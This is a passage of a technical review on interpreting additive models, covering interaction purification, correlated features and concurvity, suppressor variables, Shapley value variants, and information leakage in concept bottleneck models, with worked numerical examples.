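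There are other ways to get the same kind of split. In *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022) fit an additive model to each finished interaction term, then subtract that model from the term and add it to the main effects, in one step. EBMs now include purification in their training, according to *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025).

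### Different patients, different main effects

The weights w are part of the definition, so the same model has different main effects in different populations. Here is the bleeding model, purified for three invented groups of patients. The cells are listed in the order neither drug, A only, B only, both drugs.

| Patients in each cell | Effect of A | Effect of B | Interaction in each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
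| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 8 | 7 | 2, −2, −2, 2 |
| 45%, 45%, 5%, 5% | 4.8 | 7 | 0.4, −0.4, −3.6, 3.6 |
| 40%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 8 | 7 | 0.8, −3.2, −3.2, 0.8 |

Few patients in the second group take B, so the main effect of A is close to the 4 points A adds on its own. If a hospital started prescribing B more often, the main effect of A would grow even though the model stayed the same.

The sign of a main effect can change too. In the earlier example f = x₁ − 2x₁x₂, the main effect of x₁ was x₁ because x₂ was 1 and −1 equally often. If x₂ is 1 in 90% of cases, independently of x₁, it averages 0.8 and the main effect of x₁ becomes (1 − 1.6)x₁ = −0.6x₁.

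Lengerich and colleagues say the right weights are those of the true data distribution, which is seldom known. In their place they try equal weights for all cells, the observed frequencies, and a mixture of the two. *SCAN* instead weights by the product of the features' separate distributions, as though the features were independent. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, say the choice should depend on whether the aim is to interpret the model or the data. When features are correlated, the two aims can call for different decompositions.

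The decomposition is no longer unique if some combinations of inputs never occur. If no patient takes both drugs, then 10 + 4A + 3B fits every patient exactly and the decomposition needs no interaction, although the model would still output 25 for a patient who took both. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, analyse this case and recommend the simplest decomposition that fits the observed data, with main effects first. They stress that the ambiguity comes from gaps in the data and affects any GAM-like decomposition of sparse categorical data.

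Datasets normally leave some feature combinations unobserved. One dataset describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 features, which have about 10¹⁴ possible combinations. Main effects alone reproduced a classifier's output on this dataset almost perfectly, but that is little evidence of how the classifier would treat the combinations nobody has observed. Sparse data do not always make a model look additive, however. Main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance in the output of a neural network that classifies poker hands.

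### What purification changed on real data

Lengerich and colleagues purified GA2Ms and boosted ensembles of trees with two levels of splits on three datasets. Each boosted tree can split on one feature and then on another, and everything it learns, including main effects, goes into the table for that pair. A GA2M fits its main effects before its pairs, so purification should change it less than the boosted trees.

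One of the datasets concerns COMPAS, a system that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend and that guides bail decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and later criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and analysts have since disagreed about whether the scores are biased. Lengerich and colleagues fitted models to predict the scores and actual reoffending. Before purification, many of the main effects in the boosted trees had the opposite sign to those in the GAMs and GA2Ms. Purification brought them much closer. An auditor who read the unpurified terms could therefore have reported that a characteristic lowers the risk score when it raises the score in the purified terms.

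The choice of weights also clearly changed the strength of the main effects in the COMPAS results, but the paper is inconsistent about their direction, stating first that signs occasionally changed and then that they did not.

On the California housing data, the unpurified heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which came from the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, found a similar mixing of main effects and interactions in TreeSHAP, a widely used and fast method for computing Shapley values for trees. TreeSHAP, which can also report pairwise interactions, attributed 16% of the variance in the model's output to the interaction of latitude and longitude. Bénard's method,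 which estimates the functional ANOVA terms from a data sample, attributed 4% to it. The longitude curve from Bénard's method also had a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area that was barely visible in the TreeSHAP curve.

The third dataset, MIMIC-III, contains laboratory tests and outcomes for intensive care patients, and the models predicted death in hospital. Purification made no visible difference to the GA2M's age curve but noticeably changed the boosted trees' age curve. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, has many interactions with other variables, and its curve changed substantially even in the GA2M. Fitting main effects first had therefore reduced the problem but not removed it. Readers could also interpret the purified curve differently around a blood urea nitrogen value of 50, depending on the weights.

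Some purified curves were rougher than the originals. Purification doesn't change the model, so the roughness must have been in the interaction terms. The original curves had made the model look simpler and more stable than it was.

A purified main effect is still an average, and for independent features it is the centred partial dependence curve. Purification helps because it puts everything the average omits into the interaction terms, where a reader can find it if the model displays those terms. The unpurified readings are also correct. In the first reading of the bleeding scores, for example, 4 points is the right figure for a patient who does not take drug B.

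### Interactions that depend on the output scale

Even with the weights fixed, a model can have an interaction on one output scale and none on another. The product x₁x₂ contains an interaction, since its four-point difference is (a − a′)(b − b′). But for positive inputs,

log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂

which is additive. Lengerich and colleagues tested purification on blends of the two, (1 − λ)log(x₁x₂) + λx₁x₂. The interaction was absent at λ = 0 and grew with λ.

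The same thing happens in any GAM that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the log odds are −4 for a patient with neither of two risk factors, and each factor adds 2:

| Risk factors | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| First only | −2 | 0.119 |
| Second only | −2 | 0.119 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

In log odds, Δ is zero. In probability, each factor alone adds 0.101, so an additive model would predict 0.018 + 0.101 + 0.101 = 0.22 for a patient with both. The actual prediction is 0.5, so Δ is 0.28. The developer can therefore correctly say that the model has no interactions, while the doctor correctly sees that the second factor is far more dangerous when the first is present.

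Survival models, which predict how long patients live or machines last, can also be additive on one scale but not on another. The standard Cox model adds feature effects in the logarithm of the hazard, the risk of death or failure at a given moment. Langbein and colleagues prove that interactions appear when one decomposes the hazard itself or the probability of survival, even if the model has no interaction terms.

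The scale can also determine the sign of an interaction. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) discuss a lung cancer study by Gustavsson and colleagues. Compared with people who had neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, the risk was 21.7 times as high for those exposed to smoking alone, 10.2 times for those exposed to asbestos alone and 43.1 times for those exposed to both. If the excess risks added, the last figure would be 30.9, and if the risks multiplied, it would be 221.3. The interaction is therefore positive for risk and negative for the logarithm of risk, although only the negative interaction was statistically significant. Gustavsson and colleagues wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special campaign against smoking. The additive scale was the relevant one because the answer depends on how many extra cancers smoking causes in each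 group.

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. The bleeding interaction is removable because relabelling a score of 25 as 17 keeps the scores in order and makes drug A change the score by 4 points for everyone. But a transformation that preserves order cannot remove a reversal, where an effect changes direction between groups. In a large British study, one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (1.54 times) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67 times), and no order-preserving rescaling of risk can give those two effects the same direction. Berrington de González and Cox still advise against treating reversals as the only real interactions, because reversals are rare and many removable interactions matter in practice.

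## How correlated features disguise interactions as single-feature effects

The main effects in the bleeding model changed with the mix of patients, although the model stayed the same. A function that is pure interaction when its features are independent can even become almost all main effects when they are strongly correlated. A plain GAM then fits the function nearly perfectly, and its curves don't show the interaction.

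### A product that two parabolas can imitate

When two standard normal features (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1) have correlation r, a direct calculation gives the best additive approximation of their product, f = x₁x₂, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) prove that an additive function of two features is the best approximation exactly when the remainder averages zero at every fixed value of either feature.

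At a fixed x₁, the average of x₂ is rx₁ and the average of x₂² is r²x₁² + 1 − r². The product therefore averages rx₁². The two features play the same role, so try an approximation of the form a(x₁² + x₂²) − c. At a fixed x₁ it averages

a(1 + r²)x₁² + a(1 − r²) − c

This equals rx₁² for every x₁ if a = r/(1 + r²) and c = a(1 − r²). The best additive approximation is therefore

g(x₁, x₂) = a(x₁² + x₂²) − a(1 − r²), with a = r/(1 + r²)

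The product has variance 1 + r² and g has variance 4r²/(1 + r²), so g explains a share of 4r²/(1 + r²)².

| Correlation r | Coefficient a of each parabola | Variance explained by the two curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 99% |

An identity explains the pattern:

x₁x₂ = ½(x₁² + x₂²) − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

The first part is additive, and the second is close to zero whenever the two features are nearly equal.

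At r = 0.9, the approximation gives 3.88 at the point (2, 2), where the true value is 4. It also gives 3.88 at (2, −2), where the true value is −4. The existing data cannot expose this error, because a gap of 4 between the features is nearly nine standard deviations and practically never occurs. But correlations can weaken after deployment. Doctors may prescribe two drugs together for years because a guideline pairs them, and then the guideline changes. Here is what happens to the approximation fitted at r = 0.9 if each feature keeps its own distribution but the correlation falls:

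| Correlation after deployment | Mean squared error of g | Variance of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.80 | 1.00 |

At zero correlation, g does worse than a model that always predicts zero, which would have an error of 1. As with the mushroom classifier, a near-perfect additive fit to past data provides little evidence about feature combinations that have not yet occurred.

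The curves also depend on the sign of the correlation. At r = −0.9, the same product yields parabolas that open downwards. The product's partial dependence curves are flat at zero for every r, because they average x₁x₂ over all values of the other feature. Adding a pairwise term would solve the problem if the fitting procedure found the pair, but at r = 0.9 the interaction accounts for only about 1% of the variance, so noise can easily hide it.

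Scores that measure how well features predict an outcome can also fail to reveal the interaction. König and colleagues give the example y = x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.5 between the features. Each feature alone explains half of the variance and both together explain all of it, as for y = x₁ + x₂ with independent features. The scores match because the interaction makes the features more informative together than separately, while the correlation makes them partly redundant, and the two effects cancel. Yet by the formula above, no additive model can capture more than about 74% of the variance in the example with the interaction.

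### Concurvity

Correlation can also make the curves of a plain GAM ambiguous, even when the target contains no interaction. If two features are always equal, adding any function to the first curve and subtracting it from the second leaves every prediction on the data unchanged. This is an extreme case of concurvity, in which some function of one feature nearly equals a sum of functions of the others. Centring the curves does not remove the ambiguity, because the added function can itself be centred.

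Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, showed how badly this can affect neural additive models, whose curves are flexible enough to exploit almost any dependence. In one of their examples, x₁ is a standard normal variable, x₂ is its absolute value, and the target is x₂. The features have zero correlation, but a network can learn the absolute value of x₁ and split the prediction between two identical curves. To discourage this, Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective:

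λ · average over all pairs of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

In this example, the correlation between the two learned curves was 0.92 without the penalty and −0.03 with it.

They also trained networks on California house prices from 60 random starting points, with and without the penalty. Without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other, so they looked like two sizeable, opposing effects, whereas with it both effects were small. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed. The penalty cut the average correlation between curves from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the typical prediction error by about 10%.

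The penalty does not determine which of two correlated features the model assigns an effect to. When Siems and colleagues made x₂ an exact copy of x₁, penalised networks used one or the other, without consistently favouring either. On the housing data, the importance of longitude and latitude fell into two clusters, because the penalty pushes the model to rely on one feature of a correlated pair. Each penalised model is easier to read, but retraining may move the effect to the other feature.

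Zhang and colleagues base their main objection on this point. They generated data in which the target depends directly on three features, x₁, x₅ and x₆, while x₅ is almost exactly the square of x₃. A neural additive model given the three direct causes had a typical error of 0.528, and one given x₃ instead of x₅ had an error of 0.539. The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Both models are readable, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them about what drives the target. Zhang and colleagues accept that one stable model may be enough to automate a decision, but to learn about the data, they would rather show experts a collection of models that perform well.

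Their second example combines concurvity with a hidden interaction:

f = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

with normal features and a correlation of 0.9. As written, both single-feature terms slope downwards. But min(x₁, x₂) equals ½(x₁ + x₂) − ½|x₁ − x₂|, and the last part is small when the features are close. The best additive approximation therefore has curves with an average slope of +0.4, most of it taken from the interaction. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on this function with increasing amounts of the penalty. The curves became less correlated but stayed dependent in a nonlinear way, so it was still hard to tell what either feature contributed.

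Later work has put numbers on the ambiguity. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, study models that add the effect of an image to the effect of known variables such as age. Let ρ be the highest correlation that any function of the image can have with any function of the other variables. They prove that the average squared error in either effect is at most

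1/(1 − ρ²)

times the average squared error of the whole prediction, leaving out noise. The factor is about 5 at ρ = 0.9 and about 50 at ρ = 0.99, so a model can predict well while its separate effects are far off. When the image fully encoded the other variable, their estimates of the image's effect did not converge even with more data. A flexible network can also create concurvity between independent inputs by matching curves on a small training set, but in that case more data can help.

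Pfeuffer and colleagues also show that decorrelation changes what a model estimates. Suppose ageing alters the brain and those alterations raise the risk of a disease. If the image effect must be uncorrelated with age, it leaves out these alterations because age predicts them. The model then estimates the image's residual effect, which is a legitimate quantity but differs from the image's full contribution at a given age.

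Agreement between different fitting methods may not resolve the ambiguity. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, compared neural and tree-based additive models of California house prices and found that their curves matched closely wherever data were plentiful. Di Cecco cautions that for strongly correlated features, such as average rooms and average bedrooms, only the sum of the two curves is well determined. The methods may agree on the separate curves partly because both are biased toward smooth functions.

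### Suppressor variables

A curve can be stable and exact and still mislead a reader about the data. Let y be the quantity to predict and d an unrelated disturbance, and suppose the model receives

x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d

The difference x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly. By itself, x₂ contains no information about y, but the model must subtract it to remove the disturbance from x₁. Such a feature is called a suppressor. This model contains no interaction, so the four-point difference is zero everywhere.

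*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model therefore has to compare a patient's pressure with the baseline for their age. If an older and a younger patient both have a reading of 140, and their baselines are 130 and 120, the younger patient has the larger excess and the higher risk. The model's age curve therefore slopes downwards, and a reader could conclude that older people get the disease less often, even though age and the disease are unrelated.

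As with the asthma curve, the coefficient describes the model correctly, so *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) goes too far in arguing that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. The mistake is to read the coefficient as a fact about the world, here that x₂ is associated with y. Some standard checks don't catch this mistake. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, assigns importance to suppressors.

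For linear models, there is a remedy that replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the example, this gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend the idea to GAMs with a method called PatternGAM. It applies the same formula to the curves:

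aᵢ = Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

where ŷ is the model's score. The size of aᵢ depends on the arbitrary scale of each curve, so PatternGAM also fits a separate regression for each feature and redraws the curve as bᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ. A suppressor gets bᵢ = 0 and therefore a flat line.

Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM significantly outperforms both popular attribution methods and direct reading of GAM curves on XAI-TRIS, an image benchmark designed to count false attributions. They also applied PatternGAM to a model that predicts deaths from the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. They found that the model used some features that were uninformative about mortality, did not use some that were informative, and used some somewhat informative features in the opposite direction.

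The redrawn curves no longer show how the model computes its output. If y and d have the same variance, PatternGAM halves the slope for x₁ and flattens the curve for x₂, so the curves sum to ½x₁ instead of the prediction x₁ − x₂. A user who wants to know both what the model does and which features carry information needs the original curves as well as the redrawn ones.

Interactions create a further difficulty, because a feature that matters only jointly can also be unrelated to the target on its own. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) combines the two problems in one example. Let s₁, s₂ and d be independent normal variables with mean zero, and let

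x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d, y = the sign of s₁s₂

The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), so x₃ is a suppressor inside an interaction. LIME and other local linear methods generally give x₃ some importance, because the slope of the product with respect to x₃ is x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃. But each of the three features is independent of y on its own, so screening them one at a time would discard them all, even though x₁ and x₂ together carry information about y. The paper's own method, PatternLocal, assigns zero importance to x₃ alone. Clark and colleagues also provide methods for pairwise terms.

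### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

When the features are correlated, there are two ways to take the average predictions v(S) from which Shapley values are calculated. Write x_S for the features fixed at the case's own values. Marginal Shapley values draw the others from the whole population, whatever the fixed values are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional Shapley values draw them only from cases that share the fixed values:

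v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Many papers call the first kind interventional and the second observational.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with the model f = x₁, which ignores x₂. Both features are 0 or 1, they are always equal, and each value is equally common. Consider a case where both are 1:

| | Nothing fixed | x₁ fixed | x₂ fixed | Both fixed | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
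|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake, arguing that an explanation concerns a computation in which the inputs cause the output. Setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged, however the features are related in the outside world, so they consider the marginal average correct. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) objects that conditional averaging turns correlations into causal effects that do not exist, and calls the approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features.

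One argument for conditional values is that marginal averaging can create unrealistic inputs. It may combine one patient's height with another's weight to describe a person who could not exist. The model has had no data from which to learn sensible outputs for such inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an objection by Aas, Jullum and Løland that, in risk management, marginal averaging can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

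Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict deaths within five years. Marginal values gave no credit to body-mass index, which the model did not use, while conditional values did. This can be useful if a developer has removed a sensitive feature such as ethnicity, because conditional values may show that the model still depends on it through the remaining features.

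Chen and colleagues then tested each kind of Shapley value on a task suited to it. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another in ranked order. Predicted risk fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. The test's design nearly guarantees this result, since it changes inputs one by one and records the model's response, but a rejected applicant also wants to know how the bank's model responds to such changes.

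The other task was to find the causes of a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal values also recovered more genes when the team replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

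Neither kind of value identifies causes in the world. In the suppressor example, both generally give x₂ a non-zero value. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) therefore adds a third option, in which features are fixed according to assumed causal relations between them, and recommends it when those relations are what the explanation is about. Clark and colleagues point to a similar proposal by Martin and Haufe. In their example, ordinary Shapley values make a high body-mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and taking the causal relations into account reverses the sign.

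The choice between marginal and conditional values also affects whether a disguised interaction is visible. Return to the product x₁x₂ and its additive approximation g at r = 0.9, and explain both functions at the point (2, 1.5), where their outputs are 3.00 and 3.01:

| | Conditional: x₁ | Conditional: x₂ | Marginal: x₁ | Marginal: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product x₁x₂ | 1.84 | 0.26 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
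| Additive approximation g | 1.84 | 0.27 | 1.49 | 0.62 |

The conditional values are almost identical, although one function is a pure product and the other has no interaction, because g was derived to have the same average as the product at every fixed value of either feature. The marginal values differ, but only because they combine x₁ = 2 with values of x₂ from the whole population, half of them negative. Critics of marginal values object to these unlikely inputs, and g would fail on them if the correlation weakened.

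## Leakage: when a named concept carries other information

In the earlier examples, the inputs kept their meanings even when the model's interactions were hidden, so a column labelled "age" contained ages. Images and text have no such columns, and a single pixel means little to a reader. Some researchers therefore train a network to compute readable features first and then add those up. How much the sum tells a reader depends on how well the names describe the features, and training can make a feature carry information that its name doesn't cover.

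### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. A network g, the concept encoder, turns the input x into scores for concepts that people have named in advance, such as "black wing" for a photograph of a bird. A second function f, the head, predicts the label from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh and colleagues gave the design its present form in 2020. The head is often linear, and its weights then serve as the explanation (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025, *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*). Users can also intervene by correcting concept scores. If the network misses a black wing, an ornithologist can set that score to 1, and the head computes a new prediction.

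A linear head is additive in the concepts but not in the input, because each concept score can be any function of the whole image. Interactions can therefore sit inside the encoder, below the layer that the reader inspects. This is harmless if the encoder computes the named concept. Recognising a black wing, for example, involves interactions among many pixels, and nobody needs to see them. It becomes a problem when a score carries information beyond its concept, which researchers call leakage.

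How much can leak depends on what the encoder passes on. A hard model passes only 0 or 1, and its developers train the head separately, on the true concept values. A soft model passes a probability, and a logit model passes an unbounded number. Developers usually train both parts of a soft or logit model together, minimising

λ · (error on the concepts) + (error on the label)

The second term rewards the encoder for passing on any information that helps the head, whether or not that information belongs to the concept. A small λ gives this term more weight.

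### What 0.6 and 0.9 can mean

Suppose a network reads medical notes and the concepts are "takes drug A" and "takes drug B". The target is the bleeding score from the earlier table, and the four combinations of drugs are equally common. With hard concepts, the best linear head is the additive surrogate from before, off by 2 points for every patient. With soft concepts, it can be exact:

| Patient takes | Score for "takes A" | Score for "takes B" | Output: 2 + 20·(score for A) + 5·(score for B) |
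|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 10 |
| A only | 0.6 | 0 | 14 |
| B only | 0.3 | 1 | 13 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1 | 25 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both concepts are correct for every patient. The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 records whether the patient also takes drug B, though a reader would naturally take the two values as degrees of confidence that the patient takes drug A. The weight of 20 is misleading too, since drug A adds either 4 points or 12.

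Intervening on the score exposes the problem. If a doctor confirms that the patient on A alone does take A, and sets the score to 1, the output jumps from 14 to 22. This makes the output less accurate, even though the model's prediction about A was already correct.

Researchers noticed leakage soon after the design became popular. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, credits two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a score, and showed that an accurate concept score can depend on features that don't belong to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores let a head use information about other concepts or the label.

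### Leakage as excess information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two kinds of leakage with mutual information. I(a, b) measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(a) measures the uncertainty about a to begin with. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and y the label. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that the score carries about the label:

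CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two scores carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Both formulas subtract the information that the true concepts already carry, because a useful concept should be informative about the label. A model's overall values are averages over its concepts and pairs of concepts.

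The drug example has both kinds of leakage. The bleeding score takes four equally common values, so its entropy is 2 bits. Knowing whether a patient takes A gives 1 of those bits, but the model's score for A gives both, so CTL for drug A is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The two drugs are independent, yet the score for A also shows whether the patient takes B, so ICL is 1/√(2·1), or about 0.71.

To study how leakage develops, Parisini and colleagues trained models on two concepts and a label that is 1 if at least one of them is true. In a hard model, the scores for the first concept clustered near 0 and 1. In a soft model with λ = 1, they also clustered by the second concept and the label, but concept accuracy was essentially unchanged. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of scores for the first concept looked more like the label's than the concept's.

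Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to show the difference at all. The next table compares pairs of models on three synthetic datasets, one of number tables and two of images of simple shapes. The last column shows how much worse the head performs when given the true concepts than a head trained on them from the start.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
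|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

Both 3dshapes models predicted the concepts and labels with perfect accuracy to three decimal places, but correcting the concepts ruined one model's label predictions and didn't affect the other's.

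CTL and ICL separated the models in each pair. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and ICL's correlation was slightly weaker in most of them. The CTL correlation was lowest on HAM10K, a set of skin lesion photographs, where CTL would account for only about a quarter of the variation in shortfall between models.

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues instead rank the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the label, then train a linear classifier on the least relevant ones. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the label better than the true values do, the scores contain leaked information. They illustrate this with a model that classifies celebrities as male or female, and whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. In their experiments, they tested models that learn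 concepts from a vision-language model instead of human annotators, and found no strong link between label accuracy and the quality of the concepts.

### Why models leak

One cause of leakage is a head that is too simple for the task, as in the drug example. Parisini and colleagues added non-linear terms, mostly products of concepts, to the rules that generate the labels in the three synthetic datasets. The accuracy of a linear head trained on the true concepts then fell from 100% to 69%, 81% and 86%. Soft models with a linear head leaked more on the altered tasks in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ generally did not compensate. The concept scores now carried the interactions, which hid from readers that the head lacked them.

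The 69% is puzzling because a linear head should still be able to reach 100% under the altered TabularToy rule as printed. That rule gives label 1 when c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ is at least 2, and the condition c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ ≥ 3 gives the same label in all eight cases. The two image datasets are therefore the better evidence.

The other major cause of leakage is an incomplete list of concepts. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts needed for the task, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts capture, so the model may learn to encode spread in its score for grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

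### Low scores for a model that bypasses its concepts

CTL and ICL measure what the concept scores contain, but not whether the prediction uses them at all. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of cartoon robots in which a known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts. The paper compares a standard concept bottleneck model with three variants. CEM represents each concept as a vector instead of a number, ProbCBM represents it as a probability distribution, and ECBM trains concept detection and label prediction together.

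They also rounded the models' own concept scores to "present" or "absent". Rounding doesn't change which concepts are predicted to be present, so if accuracy falls, the final prediction must have relied on something else in the scores.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with its own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
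| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

ECBM shows almost no leakage on the leakage scores because it predicts the label directly from the image until somebody corrects a concept. Its concept scores contain little extra information because the prediction doesn't need them, so they also explain nothing about the prediction. The standard model shows the opposite error, since its concept scores contain some leaked information that its accuracy doesn't depend on. The leakage scores come from a single training run and the accuracy changes from ten, so small differences mean little, but ECBM's result follows from its design.

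The rounding test also revealed leakage in models whose developers had automated the concept labels. Standard models trained on three sets of such labels lost 5 to 11 points when their own concept answers were rounded, and 5 to 15 when those answers were replaced with the correct ones. Most of the loss therefore came from removing leaked information. On photographs of 25 bird species, Skirzyński and colleagues found that correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a model with automated concepts from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised that of a model with human-annotated concepts from 39.6% to 70.6%. This was one training run, and part of the fall may reflect automated labels that never matched the human meanings. Even so, choosing between the two models by their initial accuracy alone would have favored the one with worse concepts.

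### The argument for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of eliminating it. Real concept lists are rarely complete, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. A model without leakage cannot predict a label that depends on something outside the list.

The argument rests on a definition of benign leakage. Split the representation of each concept into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

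Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here C₋ᵢ stands for the true values of all concepts except i, and Ĉ₋ᵢ for the model's representations of them. Sufficiency means that the residuals contain all the information in the input about the label that the named concepts miss. Localization means that the overwritten part adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

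This does not justify the scores of 0.6 and 0.9, because setting either of them to 1 destroys the leaked information. It also does not justify moving the interaction into a residual. If the drug model has an unnamed unit R that equals 1 for patients on both drugs, the head 10 + 4A + 3B + 8R fits every patient. But if the network overlooks drug A in the notes of a patient who takes both, it sets A and R to 0 and outputs 13. When a doctor corrects A to 1, R stays at 0, so the output becomes 17 instead of 25. Localization fails here because, once R and B are known, A adds an average of half a bit of information about the score, when it should add one bit. The definition does allow a residual that records a separate fact, such as kidney disease, which stays valid when the doctor corrects the drug values.

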